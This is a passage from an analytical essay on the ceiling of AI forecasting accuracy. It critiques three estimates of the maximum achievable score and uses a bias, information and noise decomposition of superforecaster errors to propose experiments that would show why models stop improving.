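The first estimate converts the gaps measured by Goel and colleagues into Brier scores and then into points on the Metaculus scale. It takes a gap from fields that Alexander has just described as unusual and applies it to world events. That gap is also the amount by which traders improved on a simple model, which has no obvious connection with how much a machine could improve on superforecasters.

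The second estimate uses Samotsvety's own published record. If the team scores 50, it leads the professionals by 15 points, and adding another 15 gives a maximum of 65. But Alexander warns that the record is partly an advertisement, and one of his reviewers thought the team's true score was closer to 40. The same method would then give a maximum of 45, which is lower than the 50 he first assumed for Samotsvety.

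Alexander bases the third estimate on the advantage that a chess program can give a top human and still win. This has grown to about 2.4 pawns, which he rounds up to three because it may still be growing. He judges that three pawns is about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He then applies the same multiple to the gap between Samotsvety and the professionals in forecasting, which gives about 85. Using his range for Samotsvety, the method could give anything from 55 to 95.

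A more basic problem with the chess comparison is that chess involves no chance and both players see the whole board, so a better player can in principle avoid every mistake. World events depend partly on chance, which limits how accurate any forecaster can be, and chess provides no information about how large a part chance plays in them. Alexander answers a different objection, that chess programs can practise against themselves millions of times. He correctly says that this affects how easily an AI can reach the limit, not where the limit is.

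None of the three methods measures the limit. Alexander offers them as rough anchors and says the true figure could be very different. He also says he relied increasingly on AI for the calculations.

The last column of the table looks less impressive than it is. Suppose the market says 50% on many questions, and a calibrated AI says 64% on half of them and 36% on the rest. Of the events that happen, 64% come from the first group and 36% from the second, so the AI's average forecast for them is 0.64² + 0.36², or 54%. An average of 54% can therefore mean that the AI disagrees with the market by 14 percentage points on every question. In general, if the AI moves d away from 50% in the right direction as often as it claims, its average forecast for events that happen is

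0.5 + 2d²,

and its Brier score is 0.25 − d². The three estimates correspond to moves of about 14, 17 and 24 points, and to Brier scores of 0.23, 0.22 and 0.19.

On these questions, even the lowest estimate implies a gain of 0.02, nearly as large as the superforecasters' lead over the public in ForecastBench's 2024 study. The average gain over all questions would be smaller, because many market prices are already close to 0% or 100%. Goel and colleagues doubt that improvements of a few percent matter for most business and policy decisions, though they accept that small advantages can add up for someone who bets often.

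### Which human errors could a machine remove?

A more direct approach is to examine superforecasters' errors. Satopää and colleagues analysed forecasts from the Good Judgment Project and divided the causes of error into bias, limited information and noise. In their model, bias is a tendency to put the chance of change too high or too low. Information is how closely a forecaster's reading of the evidence follows whatever decides the outcome, from 0 for no connection to 1 for perfect foresight. Noise is variation in forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome, as when a forecaster in the coin game mistakes an unrelated flip for one that counts.

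These are their estimates for forecasts made 30 days before resolution, on the same 140 questions:

| Group | Bias | Information | Noise | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained individuals | 0.36 | 0.32 | 1.02 | 0.19 |
| Ordinary teams with training | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| Superforecasters | −0.09 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

Superforecasters did better on all three measures, and lower noise contributed most to their lead. Satopää and colleagues conclude that superforecasters' accuracy comes more from discipline than from unusually perceptive readings of the news.

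For the ordinary groups, they attribute about half of all error to noise, a quarter to bias and a quarter to missing information. These shares describe how error would fall on the way to perfect foresight, and the effect of removing noise depends on how much information a forecaster has. They therefore don't show that a machine could remove three quarters of human error by being consistent and unbiased. They also don't apply to superforecasters, whose forecasts have much less noise.

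With the superforecasters' estimated values, the same model predicts a Brier score of about 0.13. If noise and bias fall to zero and information stays at 0.60, the predicted score drops to about 0.10, a reduction of a little over a fifth. The model's predictions are clearly too high, since the superforecasters actually scored 0.08, so only the proportional reduction is useful. Applying it to their actual score suggests a rough reduction of slightly under 0.02.

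Humans working as a group can already achieve much of that gain. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. A machine competing with a superforecaster median therefore has less to gain from reducing noise, and the superforecasters' bias was already close to zero. To beat the group by a large margin, the machine would need more information or a better understanding of the same evidence, which the model also counts as information. The model can't show how much of the gap between 0.60 and 1 is due to things superforecasters missed and how much is due to things nobody could have known.

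Skill matters more when a question is further from resolving, at least within the last two months. The superforecasters' lead over ordinary trained teams was larger 60 days before resolution than in the last few days. At 60 days, their lead came mainly from lower noise and bias, while the two groups had similar amounts of information. The superforecasters gained an information advantage later, as more news became available. If the same is true of machines, they may benefit most from better judgement when a question has months to run and from better research when it is close to resolution.

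Satopää and colleagues also found one mistake that a machine could easily avoid. In the last ten days or so, superforecasters became too confident that nothing would change, perhaps because they wanted to win the tournament. A forecaster who believes an event has a 5% chance but says 0.5% will score slightly better whenever it doesn't happen, which is 95% of the time. Her score is 0.002 worse on average, but she may finish first if she's lucky. Training on a correctly implemented proper score gives a model no incentive to take that gamble, but removing the mistake would barely change the average score.

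### How to tell why a model has stopped improving

Astral Codex Ten expects the trend in AI scores to show within a year or two whether AI systems stop near human level. If they do, the trend alone won't explain why, but researchers could find out by changing one thing at a time:

| Change | If training is the limit | If information is the limit | If the events are the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
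| More training questions or a better base model | Improves | Little change | Little change |
| More evidence from before the forecast date | May improve | Improves | Little change |
| Averaging with different systems that have read the same evidence | Improves | Little change | Little change |

The extra evidence has to date from before the original forecast. Almost any forecaster improves by waiting another week, so an improvement from later news doesn't show that the earlier forecast could have been better at the time. Researchers should also try several kinds of evidence, since one unhelpful database wouldn't show that nothing else could help. In the experiments described earlier, better research still improved the models' forecasts, so those models hadn't reached the limit on accuracy set by how predictable the events were.

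The averaging test works because the true probability given some evidence, q, is a single number. Two systems that have read the same evidence and disagree can't both be right. Suppose one says 60% and the other 80%. Whether or not the event happens, a forecast of 70% scores 0.01 better than the average of their two scores. In general, the gain is a quarter of the squared difference between the forecasts:

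(p₁ − p₂)² / 4.

Researchers can calculate how much averaging two equally accurate systems' forecasts would reduce error before any question resolves. If the forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points, averaging removes 0.01 of error, so each system has at least that much avoidable error. If they differ by 4 points, the gain is only 0.0004.

In FutureEval's spring 2026 season, small teams of bots scored better than the best bot alone, so the best bot hadn't reached the limit of accuracy. But each bot did its own research, so some of the gain may have come from pooling different evidence.

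Agreement between forecasters is harder to interpret. In the Fragile Families Challenge, Salganik and colleagues found that the size of an error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the method. Irreducible uncertainty would produce this pattern, but so could missing information, because every team used the same survey and none could know about Lola's neighbour. AI systems may also agree because they copy the same market price or learnt from the same text. Their agreement would be stronger evidence of irreducible uncertainty if they had different base models and no access to market prices, and particularly if a wide search for further evidence didn't change their forecasts.

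Researchers could also look for patterns in the errors by training a new model to predict, from facts known on the forecast date, when the existing systems' forecasts will be too high or too low. Goel and colleagues ran a narrower version of this test on the football market. If the new model succeeds on new questions, the existing systems have failed to use some of the available information. Failure would be weaker evidence that they used all of it, because the new model might have the same weaknesses or too few questions to learn from.

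Simulations avoid this problem because researchers can run the same situation many times and calculate the best possible score. They could train a forecaster on events in a simulated world like the one Martin and colleagues built, then compare its score with the best possible one. If the forecaster did much worse despite having plenty of questions and all the relevant information, the cause would be the training method or the base model. If it matched the best possible score, the same method could still fail on real events, where there are fewer questions and nobody knows which facts matter.
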